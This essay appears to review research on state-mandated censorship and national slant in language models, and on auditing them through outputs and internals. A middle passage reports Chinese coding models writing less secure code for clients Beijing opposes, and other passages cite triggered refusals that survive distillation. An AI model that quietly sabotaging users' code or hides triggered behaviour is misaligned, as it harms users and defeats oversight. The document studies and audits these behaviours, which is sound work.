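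To test the effect of such text, the researchers further pretrained Meta's Llama 2 13B on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. According to Osmonbekov, the original model's output described China as an autocracy, while the output of a version trained on 64,000 documents described it as democratic and used the party's idea of "people's democracy".

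This experiment shows that state media in the training data can slant a model even if no one trains it to censor. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models, where the same text is mixed with far more other material.

Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who didn't know which model or language each answer came from judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Osmonbekov's figures for individual models range from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, with GPT-4o at 84 percent. These models are American, so a more favourable answer in Chinese is poor evidence of a state mandate.

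Models showed a similar pattern across 37 countries, giving more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* concedes that none of the studies alone could prove its claim. Together, the training experiment and the audits make a reasonably strong case.

Censorship also removes material from training text, and a model trained on what remains may be less likely to express the views the censors removed. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this censorship bias in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They built a classifier that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy, and they found evidence of the bias in every model they tested. At that accuracy, the classifier is useful for comparing many answers but can't establish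 the origin of a single one.

In languages with little web text, it may be harder to tell a state mandate from the effects of training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of the web data in Uyghur. A model could repeat an official account in Uyghur mainly because its training data in that language contained few other accounts.

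In all these cases, a government's control of the press helped cause the slant, but no rule required the model to have it. Qwen2.5's slant is harder to explain this way. The base version was close to neutral in both English (−0.15) and Chinese (about −0.02). The post-trained version leaned towards China more in English (+2.91) than in Chinese (+1.92), whereas Waight and colleagues found the opposite in American models. Training data and language remain a more plausible explanation for GLM-5. On the most sensitive topics, CEIAS found that it inserted official messaging into 8 percent of its answers in English and 62 percent in Mandarin.

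### Censorship inherited from another model

Censorship could also spread through distillation, when developers train a model on another model's answers. The research behind a Swedish article, *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026), found the opposite of the article's claim that a model trained this way could inherit Chinese state censorship.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco company. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the Chinese model used as the teacher, generated the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model trained on its output generated the claim that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

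*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post by CTGT's founder (cgorlla), describes how the company used DeepSeek to teach financial reasoning to versions of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT then tested the models on 152 matched pairs of questions, such as one about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two kinds of question differed by 45 points, while each newly trained model stayed within one point of the American model it started from.

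The training examples contained nothing sensitive about China, so the experiment tested only whether censorship spreads through unrelated material. Other traits can spread this way. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a model that preferred them. But cgorlla says earlier research predicts no such effect when teacher and student start from different weights, as they did in the censorship experiment. CTGT plans to repeat the experiment with a Chinese student model such as Qwen, which would be a harder test.

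The training method also affects what a student model inherits from its teacher. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teachers that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on the teachers' next-token probabilities could inherit much more. Censorship resembles this triggered refusal because it affects only a small set of subjects.

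A student model is more likely to inherit censorship when the teacher's answers include political ones. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which the censorship of DeepSeek's R1 carried over to models distilled from it. Some of those students began as Qwen models, however, so part of their censorship may have come from Alibaba. An auditor should test the student as it was before distillation before attributing its censorship to the teacher. If the censorship came from the teacher, a Chinese rule may be an indirect cause even though no rule applied to the company that trained the student.

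### GLM and the same law

Zhipu and Alibaba are subject to the same law, but in Frank's Chinese-language test, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B mostly gave accurate answers, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B nearly always repeated the official line. Alibaba's models also differ from each other. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 prompts about censored subjects to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. That count doesn't show how many of the other answers followed the official line.

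The law may have contributed to Qwen's answers even though GLM answers differently. A company could rely mainly on filters in its Chinese service and still publish a relatively open model, since the *Interim Measures* don't obviously cover downloads. Alibaba may have chosen to build the restrictions into the model instead. Qwen's answers would then depend on both the law and a company decision, and might be different if either were absent.

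GLM-4 also isn't representative of all of Zhipu's models. GLM-Z1 has the same architecture but different post-training, and its Chinese answers followed the official line much more closely than GLM-4's. Since the company and the law are the same, this is evidence that post-training causes the difference, though it doesn't show why Zhipu trained the two models differently. When CEIAS tested the later GLM-5 on Taiwan, half the answers showed significant censorship.

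An auditor could learn more by putting the same questions to Zhipu's service in China and its downloadable model in the same week. If the service blocked questions that the model answered accurately, the company would appear to be using filters to comply. If both gave the official line, the restriction would probably be in the model's weights.

### Code written for different clients

Security researchers have reported that some Chinese models write less secure code for clients or causes that Beijing opposes. In Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, attacks succeeded 11 percentage points more often against programs for an American defence contractor than against those for a Chinese one. Luria reports that the model wrote 190 programs for each client. If all of them ran, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were also more likely to let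 any user read other users' stored secrets.

The security company CrowdStrike found something similar in its 2025 tests of DeepSeek-R1, which Luria also summarises. The model wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when the request mentioned Tibet, compared with 19 percent otherwise. When asked for a web application for a Uyghur community centre, it left out logins.

Both studies offer evidence that these models treat matched requests differently, but the premise that state rules require this behavior is much weaker here. China's rules restrict what a model may say about politics, and nothing in the *Interim Measures* or the 2025 standard calls for giving foreign clients insecure code.

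The DeepSeek result could be a side effect of censorship training. A model that has learned to avoid Tibet and the Uyghurs may give shorter or less careful answers whenever they come up, even in a programming task. This explains the result for an American contractor less well, because the contractor isn't an obvious target of political censorship. Deliberate sabotage would explain both cases, but then it is odd that more than half of the Chinese contractor's programs were also hackable.

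Hirundo also reports that the gaps disappeared after it removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party from the weights, which it takes as proof that the weakness was in the weights. Hirundo had already ruled out Alibaba's online filters by running the model on its own machines, but the experiment doesn't show that political alignment caused the gaps. Further training of almost any kind might change how a model reacts to a client's name, just as training on ordinary instruction data weakened Qwen's censorship in Casademunt and colleagues' experiments. Hirundo could test this by retraining another copy on unrelated material and attacking its programs in the same way.

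The findings are a good reason to check code from these models, but they are weak evidence of a state mandate because even Hirundo can't establish intent.

### What only documents or testimony can show

Suppose two companies train identical models on identical examples, one because a regulator demanded it and the other because its founder is patriotic. The weights would be the same, because a motive affects them only through the training it leads to. No one could tell from a probe, ablation or feature which company was following a rule.

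The mechanism of a refusal doesn't show where the refusal came from. *How Alignment Routes* found gate and amplifier heads in Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B that resemble those in Qwen3-8B. Both models come from American developers, so this kind of structure evidently can arise without Chinese rules.

Internal evidence is better at ruling out other explanations than at confirming a state mandate. If steering or retraining gets the model to state the facts, missing data can't explain the refusal. If only the post-trained version treats the topic differently, web text is a less likely cause. Checkpoints from each stage of post-training would narrow down the cause further, perhaps to the safety training, but Bladon and Bent point out that developers don't disclose enough to separate the stages.

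To show that a company acted because of a rule, an auditor would need records of the decision, such as the company's instructions to the people who rated answers, its correspondence with the regulator, or testimony from staff who built the training set. A model's own explanation is no substitute for these. Llama 4 Maverick cited Chinese law when it refused to criticise Xi, but that law doesn't require Meta to refuse such a request from Australia.

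A list of test questions might be the most useful document. Staunstrup cites a 2024 Axios report that Chinese authorities require companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model answers safely, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that it should refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

An auditor with such a list could compare the model's answers to listed questions with its answers to equally sensitive questions that aren't on it. If the model refused mainly the listed ones, the company had probably trained it on the list, which would connect the refusals to a government requirement. If it refused both equally, the result would be ambiguous, because training on the list could also have taught it to refuse similar questions.

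## How models from different countries compare

Readings along a political direction cannot be compared directly between models. Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so a reading of 3 could be extreme in one model and negligible in another. Models also start training from random weights, so two models can learn the same concept but store it in different entries of their activation vectors.

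An auditor can learn something by measuring the angle between two directions within each model and comparing those angles across models, but not by comparing a direction in one model with a direction in another. Suppose model A has the direction (1, 0) for political sensitivity and (0.6, 0.8) for harmful requests. Model B is an exact copy, except that the two entries are swapped, so its directions are (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). For directions of length one, the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. Between the two models' political directions it is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the concepts are unrelated. But the cosine between the political and harmful directions is 0.6 in both models.

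### Moving a direction from Qwen to GLM

Frank applied the political direction from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-9B, whose activations also have 4,096 entries. The Qwen direction had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM's own political direction, and applying it reduced GLM's refusals from five to four out of 48. Frank concludes that the two models appear to have learned independent representations of the same concept.

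The practical lesson, that an auditor has to find a new direction for each model, is sound. The broader conclusion doesn't follow, because models A and B also had a cosine of zero even though they were identical apart from the order of their entries. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero, so a cosine of 0.004 is expected from two unrelated coordinate systems. The refusal count adds little evidence, since GLM refused only five times to begin with and removing unrelated directions had changed as many as two refusals.

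A fairer test would first use ordinary text to learn a translation between the two models, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for their features, and then apply the translated direction. This would also work for models of different sizes. Frank couldn't try his version on DeepSeek-R1-7B or Phi-4-mini, whose activations have 3,584 and 3,072 entries.

### Political and safety directions in five models

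Frank compared the political and safety directions in five models, using 120 pairs of safety prompts, and found low cosine similarities between the two directions in Yi, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B.

| Layers | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
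| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

The two directions are almost unrelated in four of the models. In GLM's early layers they nearly coincide, with a cosine of 0.93, but that result comes from one set of prompts. When Frank recomputed the political direction from a broader set of prompts on eight subjects, GLM's cosine at layer 6 was only 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.30. The higher figure might mean that Zhipu's model reuses part of its safety machinery for the political topics in the original prompts, but it does not describe how GLM treats politics in general.

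A few very large entries can also inflate the cosine between two directions. If the second entry in each of model B's directions were ten times larger, the directions would be (0, 10) and (0.8, 6), and their cosine would rise from 0.6 to 0.99. An auditor could check for this in GLM by rescaling the entries before measuring the angle.

The pattern doesn't follow national lines. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini resembles Qwen and DeepSeek, while GLM looks different from them, even though its developer is subject to the same law as Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

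Frank's first estimates used only eight pairs of safety prompts and were badly wrong. They put the cosine between Qwen's political and safety directions at 0.14 to 0.45 in the middle layers, where the larger set never gives more than 0.06. For GLM at layer 6, they gave −0.11 instead of 0.93. A small set of prompts can easily share an accidental feature. Suppose the political direction is (1, 0) and the true safety direction is (0, 1), so the cosine is 0. If most of the eight harmful prompts mention the police or a government, the safety direction estimated from the difference between the averages might be (1, 1), which would give a cosine of 0.71.

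Frank's figures suggest that the choice of prompts mattered more than their number, though he attributes the errors to noise from the small sample. When he repeatedly drew eight pairs from the larger collection, the confidence interval for Yi was only 0.10 wide, far too narrow to explain why Yi's estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The original eight pairs were probably unlike the rest, and a hundred more of the same kind might have been just as misleading.

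### Comparisons that can work

Auditors can compare models by how much the same intervention changes their behaviour. The auditor uses the same prompts to find each model's political direction, scales the intervention to that model's natural range, and grades the answers before and after. Suppose official-line answers fall from 60 to 30 percent in one model and from 10 to 5 percent in another. The rate halves in both, but the first drop is 30 points and the second only 5, so the auditor should report both the relative and the absolute change. With 48 questions, the second drop is only two or three answers, which may be no more than an unrelated direction would cause.

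A crosscoder avoids the problem of different coordinates by describing two models with a single list of features. This let Jiralerspong and Bricken look for American exceptionalism in Llama and Qwen at once. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each pair of models, so feature strengths can't be compared directly across pairs. Comparing five countries would require one crosscoder for all five models, or a translation from each into a common space.

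In the third option, which requires no access to a model's internals, the auditor asks every model the same questions about its own government and about other governments. Liu and colleagues come closest to this design by asking models for help with lawful political activity. The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that each group of models refused, by where the request was set.

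| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The foreign settings include Washington, Chicago and Boston, so the American models refused none of the requests about their own country. They refused requests about China most often. The published regression implies that they refused about two thirds of the requests to organise people against the Chinese government. These refusals might serve to protect the user, since organising a protest is riskier in China than in Canada.

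The American models' caution about China gives the auditor a baseline. The gap between China and the foreign settings is 62.1 points in the Chinese models and 22.9 in the American ones, which leaves 39.2 points that are particular to the Chinese models. Liu and colleagues warn that even such a difference can't show the effect of a law, because models from different countries also differ in training data, design and company decisions.

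The Chinese models' gap was about 42 points smaller in Chinese than in English. These models deflected in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, but counting deflections as refusals did not remove the difference between languages.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), by contrast, found that DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 both refused political content with little malicious intent, and that the country a prompt was about had no effect on refusals. But the study used existing controversial and censored material from several sources, so prompts about different countries may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues' closely matched requests are a better test of whether the country matters.

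### Russian models

In July 2026, Russia adopted its first AI law, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. AEB's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that the law creates two categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. To qualify for either, a model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". In Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko says it was important "to give Russian AI its own color".

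The law mostly rewards compliance instead of compelling it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026), developers of models in the two categories are entitled to state support, and the government may reserve certain uses for those models, primarily in state information systems. Other models, including foreign ones, remain legal. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open licence, so a Russian company could apparently build one on Qwen. The resulting model might inherit Chinese censorship as well as any added under the Russian rules.

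Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, reported that major companies and business associations criticised the first draft and that lawmakers accepted only some of their objections. The obligations for developers of sovereign and national models begin on 1 March 2027. On 9 October 2026, officials were still drafting the detailed rules on values, according to Samusenko's *Разрабатываются подзаконные акты о духовных ценностях в искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a report in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Nobody outside the government can therefore say yet which answers would violate traditional values.

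Russian models already refused many political questions before this law existed. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, refused very often in Russian, and refused more questions about Russian-born figures than about any others. The study suggests the companies may have tailored their training or moderation to a domestic audience.

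In some of the responses the study counted as refusals, the model only said it did not know the person. Ignorance could explain some of YandexGPT's many refusals in Spanish, but it doesn't easily explain refusals in Russian about Russians, whom these models should know best. The pattern therefore looks like a deliberate restriction, though the study can't show whether a law, company caution or both caused it.

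GigaChat and YandexGPT often replied with stock refusals, which could come from a filter or from training, so the replies alone can't show whether the restriction is in the weights. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper on Sber's models, mentions that the API includes a "censorship filter". The developers released three GigaChat models openly, so an auditor could separate the filter's effect from that of training by comparing a downloaded model with the API. The studies of models' internal representations by Frank, by Casademunt and colleagues, and by Jiralerspong and Bricken include no Russian model.

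### Gulf, Indian and European models

Those three studies also include no models from the Gulf states or India, and there are none among Liu and colleagues' ten models or the 25 in Ozerov's main chart. Other researchers may have tested such models, but these comparisons offer no evidence on whether an Emirati model avoids criticising the ruling families or whether an Indian model favours its government's account of Kashmir.

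An auditor would first have to find out which laws in each country apply to a model's answers, since a general speech law may cover them without mentioning AI. Internal tests are possible for some models, such as Falcon, whose weights are published by Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The auditor might ask Falcon, in both Arabic and English, about jailed critics in the Emirates and in Turkey.

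European models appear in the output tests, but the questions are about other countries. Ozerov asked France's Mistral Large 4 and Germany's Kolibri-1 about China. Liu and colleagues set some requests in Paris, Berlin and Rome, but tested no European model. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that Mistral's model refused in its own words more often than most models, though some of those refusals may again be admissions of ignorance. These results don't show whether Mistral's models treat the French government more favorably than the German one.

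European countries also have speech laws that a developer might train a model to follow, such as Germany's law against Holocaust denial. An auditor could check whether such a law had affected a model by comparing its refusals in German with those of American models on the same prompts. Most developers would train a model not to deny the Holocaust even without a law, so a refusal alone would be weak evidence of the law's effect.

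### American models and the order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

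Much of the text supports reading the order as a demand for neutrality. It doesn't give an official account of any event or list questions that a model must refuse. Developers may include an ideological judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it, and they can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order applies only to federal purchases and says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. One example it gives is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which is a factual error regardless of one's views on diversity policies.

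However, the order names only one political side's ideas as dogma. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which academics study. A company that wanted a federal contract could reasonably conclude that its model should say less about them. If a company fails to correct a breach, an agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Because companies often sell the same model to everyone, a change made for the government could also reach the public. Brookings, a Washington research institution, questions what a ban on "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice.

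Later documents use more neutral wording. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models. It expires after two years unless the office's director decides otherwise. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own guidance on carrying out these requirements.

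The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has drafted a standard contract clause. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of dogma and required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft drops the example and replaces "commercial efforts" with a requirement to ensure compliance. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the June version was still a proposal when the agency published it.

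These changes make the neutral reading more plausible, but the order's definition of DEI still stands, and much depends on which answers agencies treat as violations. An auditor could look for an effect by comparing versions of a model from before and after the guidance. The questions should cover contested findings that each political side dislikes, such as research on hiring discrimination and on the costs of regulation. If the newer version left out accurate information only about discrimination, pressure on viewpoints would be a likely explanation, although the company might have had other reasons for the change.

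The published tests don't answer this question. Liu and colleagues tested requests about subjects such as pensions, elections and online speech, not the concepts in the order. The Oversight Board's test showed that Llama 4 Maverick would criticise Trump, but it didn't show how the model describes research on race. Jiralerspong and Bricken found internal evidence of American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released a year before the order.

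The guidance could also help auditors of foreign models. An agency that needs more information may ask a vendor whether any training took place outside the United States and what changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. An honest answer from a company selling a product built on Qwen could give auditors documentary evidence that they can't get from the model's weights. But the guidance advises agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable, so it does little to help auditors test the internals of a closed model.

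### National slants without a legal mandate

Many models may favour a country even though no law requires it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that Google's Gemini, accessed through its public interface with safety filters, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google's caution about politicians is a more likely reason than a government rule. Ozerov's chart appears to list models from most to least favourable to China, with South Korea's Solar Pro 4 above four Chinese models. Chinese rules don't bind its developer, though the model may have learned from text those rules helped shape.

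Putting these slants in the same category as state-mandated censorship would make the category cover nearly every model, since all models learn from text with some national perspective. The remedies also differ, because a developer can correct a slant from its training data by changing the data, while a company that must obey a content rule may not be free to correct the answer. Still, a user who gets a one-sided answer is equally misinformed whatever the cause, and a government that controls the press can influence a model without regulating it, as Waight and colleagues showed. It therefore makes more sense to measure slant the same way for every model and to judge the evidence for its cause separately.

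Under the definition used for Chinese models, a rule can require the slant or reward it. This matters for Russia, where the incentive is state support, and for the United States, where it is government contracts. It would be state-mandated censorship if an American company removed accurate research on discrimination from its model's answers to win a contract. Stopping the model from changing the race of historical figures would not count, because the new output would be more accurate and leave nothing out.

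A German model's refusal to write Holocaust denial would also count as state-mandated if Germany's law against it was a reason for the refusal. Many people who object to China's rules would defend that law. Calling a refusal state-mandated means that the law helped cause it, not that the law is unjustified.

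## What internal evidence adds to an audit

Anyone who can query a model can ask it about its own government and about others. An internal audit also takes the model's weights, computing power and specialist skill, so it has to offer something in return. The usual argument for one goes like this:

1. A censored model's answers can look clean.
2. The cause of the censorship is still inside the model when they do.
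3. Researchers have tools that can read this cause.
4. Internal evidence therefore reveals censorship that output tests miss.

In an early appeal from January 2025, Rager and Bau urged humanity to "crack open and look inside AI", but their own evidence about DeepSeek R1 was text that the model wrote.

### Testing the argument

A model's answers can look uncensored if the test is too narrow or too short. Qwen3.5 passes any test that only counts refusals, but its answers visibly follow the official line. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered with a plain yes. But Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) reports that a related model, GLM 5.3, adopted the Chinese government's account in 15 percent of its answers to 803 prompts. The two models may differ, but one critical answer is not enough to show that either is uncensored. In these cases, auditors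 can find the slant with a better output test, without examining the model's internal representations.

State-mandated censorship is defined by a model's answers, so a model that showed none in any language, setting or wording would not be censored. A hidden cause would matter only if something, such as a trigger phrase or further training, could later make it affect the answers. The argument for internal evidence is therefore about conditions the auditor hasn't tested.

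An auditor can also mistake a harmless signal for the cause of censorship. Phi-4-mini recognises sensitive Chinese topics about as well as Qwen does but rarely repeats the party's account, so finding that recognition in a model whose answers show no censorship is no evidence of hidden censorship. The auditor would have to find the routing from recognition to censored answers, and existing tools don't measure that directly. Frank only infers it from his interventions, and Cyberey and Evans' readings cover refusals but not official-line answers.

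The conclusion therefore needs a direct demonstration. An auditor who didn't know which models were censored would have to identify a censored model from its internals alone, after it had passed a thorough output test. Further questioning would then have to confirm the result. Frank, Casademunt and colleagues, and Jiralerspong and Bricken did not attempt this.

### Finding censorship and explaining it

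Most published work, including papers by Frank, by Casademunt and colleagues, and by Cyberey and Evans, explains censorship that was already visible in a model's output. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, from May 2026, gives an unusually detailed explanation. It describes three directions, for whether the content is sensitive to China, whether to refuse, and whether to deflect or give propaganda. Layers 11 to 20 compute them, and later layers turn the combination into text. Steering the model along one direction at the right layer switches it from one behaviour to another. Around layer 24, the decision appears in Chinese tokens even when the request is about bank phishing, which suggests that political censorship uses some of the same mechanisms as ordinary safety refusals.

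If the account is right, it explains how one model can refuse some questions and slant its answers to others. Frank had already found by reading Qwen3.5's answers that they follow the official line, so the account did not reveal this.

Jiralerspong and Bricken came closer to finding something that questioning a model would miss. They expected political features in Qwen, but the feature for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B surprised them. Their search was useful because it found a behaviour they hadn't thought to test. However, a good set of questions could also have found it, since anyone who asked the model for song lyrics could see the refusals.

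### Cheap methods that do as well

The most serious objection to internal audits is that simple methods that rely only on prompts and outputs often match or beat them. In Casademunt and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, placing 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt worked as well as steering or removing the refusal direction, and the better form of self-grading beat the probe.

Adding answers to the prompt made the model more honest even when the answers came from ordinary chats that had nothing to do with truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that a model's censorship training may weaken in a long conversation. But adding more than 16 examples worked less well.

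Some output methods failed. Having the models continue the user's side of the conversation made them less honest than no intervention did. Access to the weights helped with the smaller Qwen model, where honesty training recovered the most facts. But honesty training changes the weights and then relies on the model's answers, so its success doesn't show that reading activations is worthwhile.

Researchers also need a model's answers to validate internal methods. They judge a falsehood probe by whether it agrees with people or models that have checked the answers. If a probe flags an accurate account of Tiananmen as deceptive, the auditor will normally conclude that the probe is wrong.

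### What internal methods can add

One reply to this objection is that a probe requires less computation than self-grading. A probe uses activations that the model has already computed, while self-grading often requires the model to write a long assessment. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a 300-token assessment takes about 4.8 trillion operations. Applying a probe to one activation with 4,096 entries takes about 8,000 operations.

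False alarms can cancel this saving. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 answers from Qwen3-32B, of which 1,000 are untruthful. At the rates Casademunt and colleagues measured, the probe would flag 857 of the untruthful answers and 3,870 of the truthful ones, so 18 percent of its flags would be correct. Self-grading would flag 809 and 747, and 52 percent would be correct. If people have to check every flag, the probe takes more work than self-grading. The newer probes by Hollinsworth and colleagues may do much better, but an auditor would first need a threshold for flagging answers that works on political subjects.

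A second reply is that internal evidence can help diagnose the cause. Nous Research says it "addressed a potential root cause" of the slant when it retrained a Qwen model, but it supports this with scores for the model's answers, which don't show whether the model has lost a censorship mechanism or learned to override it. Interventions on the model's internal representations can help determine which happened, and can show whether refusals and official-line answers depend on the same direction. This information is much more useful to a company repairing a model than to a journalist deciding whether to rely on its answers.

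Internal evidence seems most promising for finding subjects that nobody thought to ask about. A crosscoder can find a feature for a slant without a list of political questions. An automated search can also work through text alone. The crawler in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found 31 of 36 forbidden topics with 1,000 prompts. But it looks for topics that a model refuses to discuss, so it could miss those on which a model fluently repeats the official line. A crosscoder might have an advantage in finding those topics.

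A controlled experiment would do more than further argument to settle whether access to a model's internals improves an audit. Researchers could train several models to take a government's side in obscure disputes and leave others unchanged. One team of auditors would get the weights, and another team with the same budget would get only a chat window. If the team with the weights found more of the trained biases without wrongly flagging more of the unchanged models, internal audits would be justified.

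### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a Chinese open-weight model treats the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation. An answer that follows the official line blames the weather and plays down government policy. The auditor has both the base version and the finished model, and grades 100 answers in each condition. The numbers in this example are invented.

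| Questions and model | Accurate | Official-line | Refused | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese famine, finished model | 25 | 62 | 6 | 7 |
| Famines in other countries, finished model | 88 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Uncontroversial Chinese history, finished model | 94 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Chinese famine, base version | 70 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Chinese famine, political direction removed | 66 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
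| Chinese famine, unrelated direction removed | 27 | 59 | 6 | 8 |
| Uncontroversial Chinese history, political direction removed | 92 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The finished model answers accurately about other famines and about uncontroversial Chinese history, so neither famine nor China alone explains the slant. The base version repeats the official line far less often, which suggests that post-training introduced the slant.

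To test whether the model represents the famine as a sensitive subject, the auditor trains a probe to distinguish other sensitive Chinese subjects from uncontroversial Chinese history. The auditor then tests the probe on a balanced set of questions about the famine and uncontroversial Chinese history. It classifies 92 percent of them correctly, compared with 51 percent when trained on shuffled labels. The probe can't succeed just by detecting that a question is about China, because both groups are.

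To test what the model knows, the auditor has historians check 20 facts about the famine. The model's ordinary answers contain 4 of these facts, but its answers contain 15 when the prompt includes truthful answers to unrelated questions. The auditor also asks about 20 invented atrocities, and the model affirms only one, so it isn't agreeing with anything critical of the government.

To intervene, the auditor computes a political direction from the other sensitive subjects and removes it at a strength of 1. Official-line answers about the famine fall from 62 to 21, and accurate ones rise from 25 to 66. The model still answers ordinary questions about Chinese history. Removing an unrelated direction instead changes little.

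The auditor can conclude that the model recognises the topic, has learned many of the facts, and suppresses them through a mechanism that also affects its answers on other political subjects. Most of the evidence for this comes from the model's answers. Without the probe or the ablation, the auditor would still know that the model withholds facts it can produce and that the slant appeared in post-training.

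The internal tests also show that a direction built without any famine questions accounts for about two thirds of the official-line answers. The 21 that remained after ablation may come from a separate mechanism, or the ablation may have been incomplete. To look for censored subjects missing from the original list, the auditor could run thousands of varied questions through the model, take a reading along the same direction for each, and grade the answers with the highest readings.

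### From results to a diagnosis

Different results would have led to different diagnoses. The table below applies only to topics on which the model has already refused to answer or given the official line, because a model that recognises a topic, has the facts and states them freely needs no diagnosis.

| Recognises the topic | Facts the auditor can draw out | Result of the intervention | Likely diagnosis |
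|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Most | Accurate answers | Suppressed knowledge, with the direction helping to control the suppression |
| Yes | Most | Fewer refusals, more official-line answers | The direction controls refusal, and something else controls the slant |
| Yes | Most | Wrong events or nonsense | The direction also carries facts, or the intervention was too strong |
| Yes | Most | No change | Suppression through another direction or several routes |
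| Yes | Few | Made-up answers instead of refusals | A trained refusal on a subject the model knows little about |
| Yes | Only as claims by critics | Official-line answers continue | The model probably learned the official account as fact |
| No | Most | No change | A broad slant that doesn't depend on recognising the topic, or a poor probe |
| No | Few | No change | Ignorance |

Diagnoses that depend on a method failing are the least trustworthy. If no method draws out a fact, the model may lack it, or the methods may be too weak. An ablation that changes nothing may have removed the wrong direction.

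A slant learned from training data is also hard to confirm in a finished model. According to Fortune (2026), Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 for their retraining experiment because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media. They could therefore attribute its new slant to the text they added. An auditor of a commercial Chinese model has no such starting point, and would need the base version or a sample of the training data.

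### Models sold as uncensored

Several companies publish or sell versions of Chinese models and say they have removed the censorship. These models are well suited to an internal audit because a seller may have corrected the answers buyers are likely to check but left the censorship mechanism in place.

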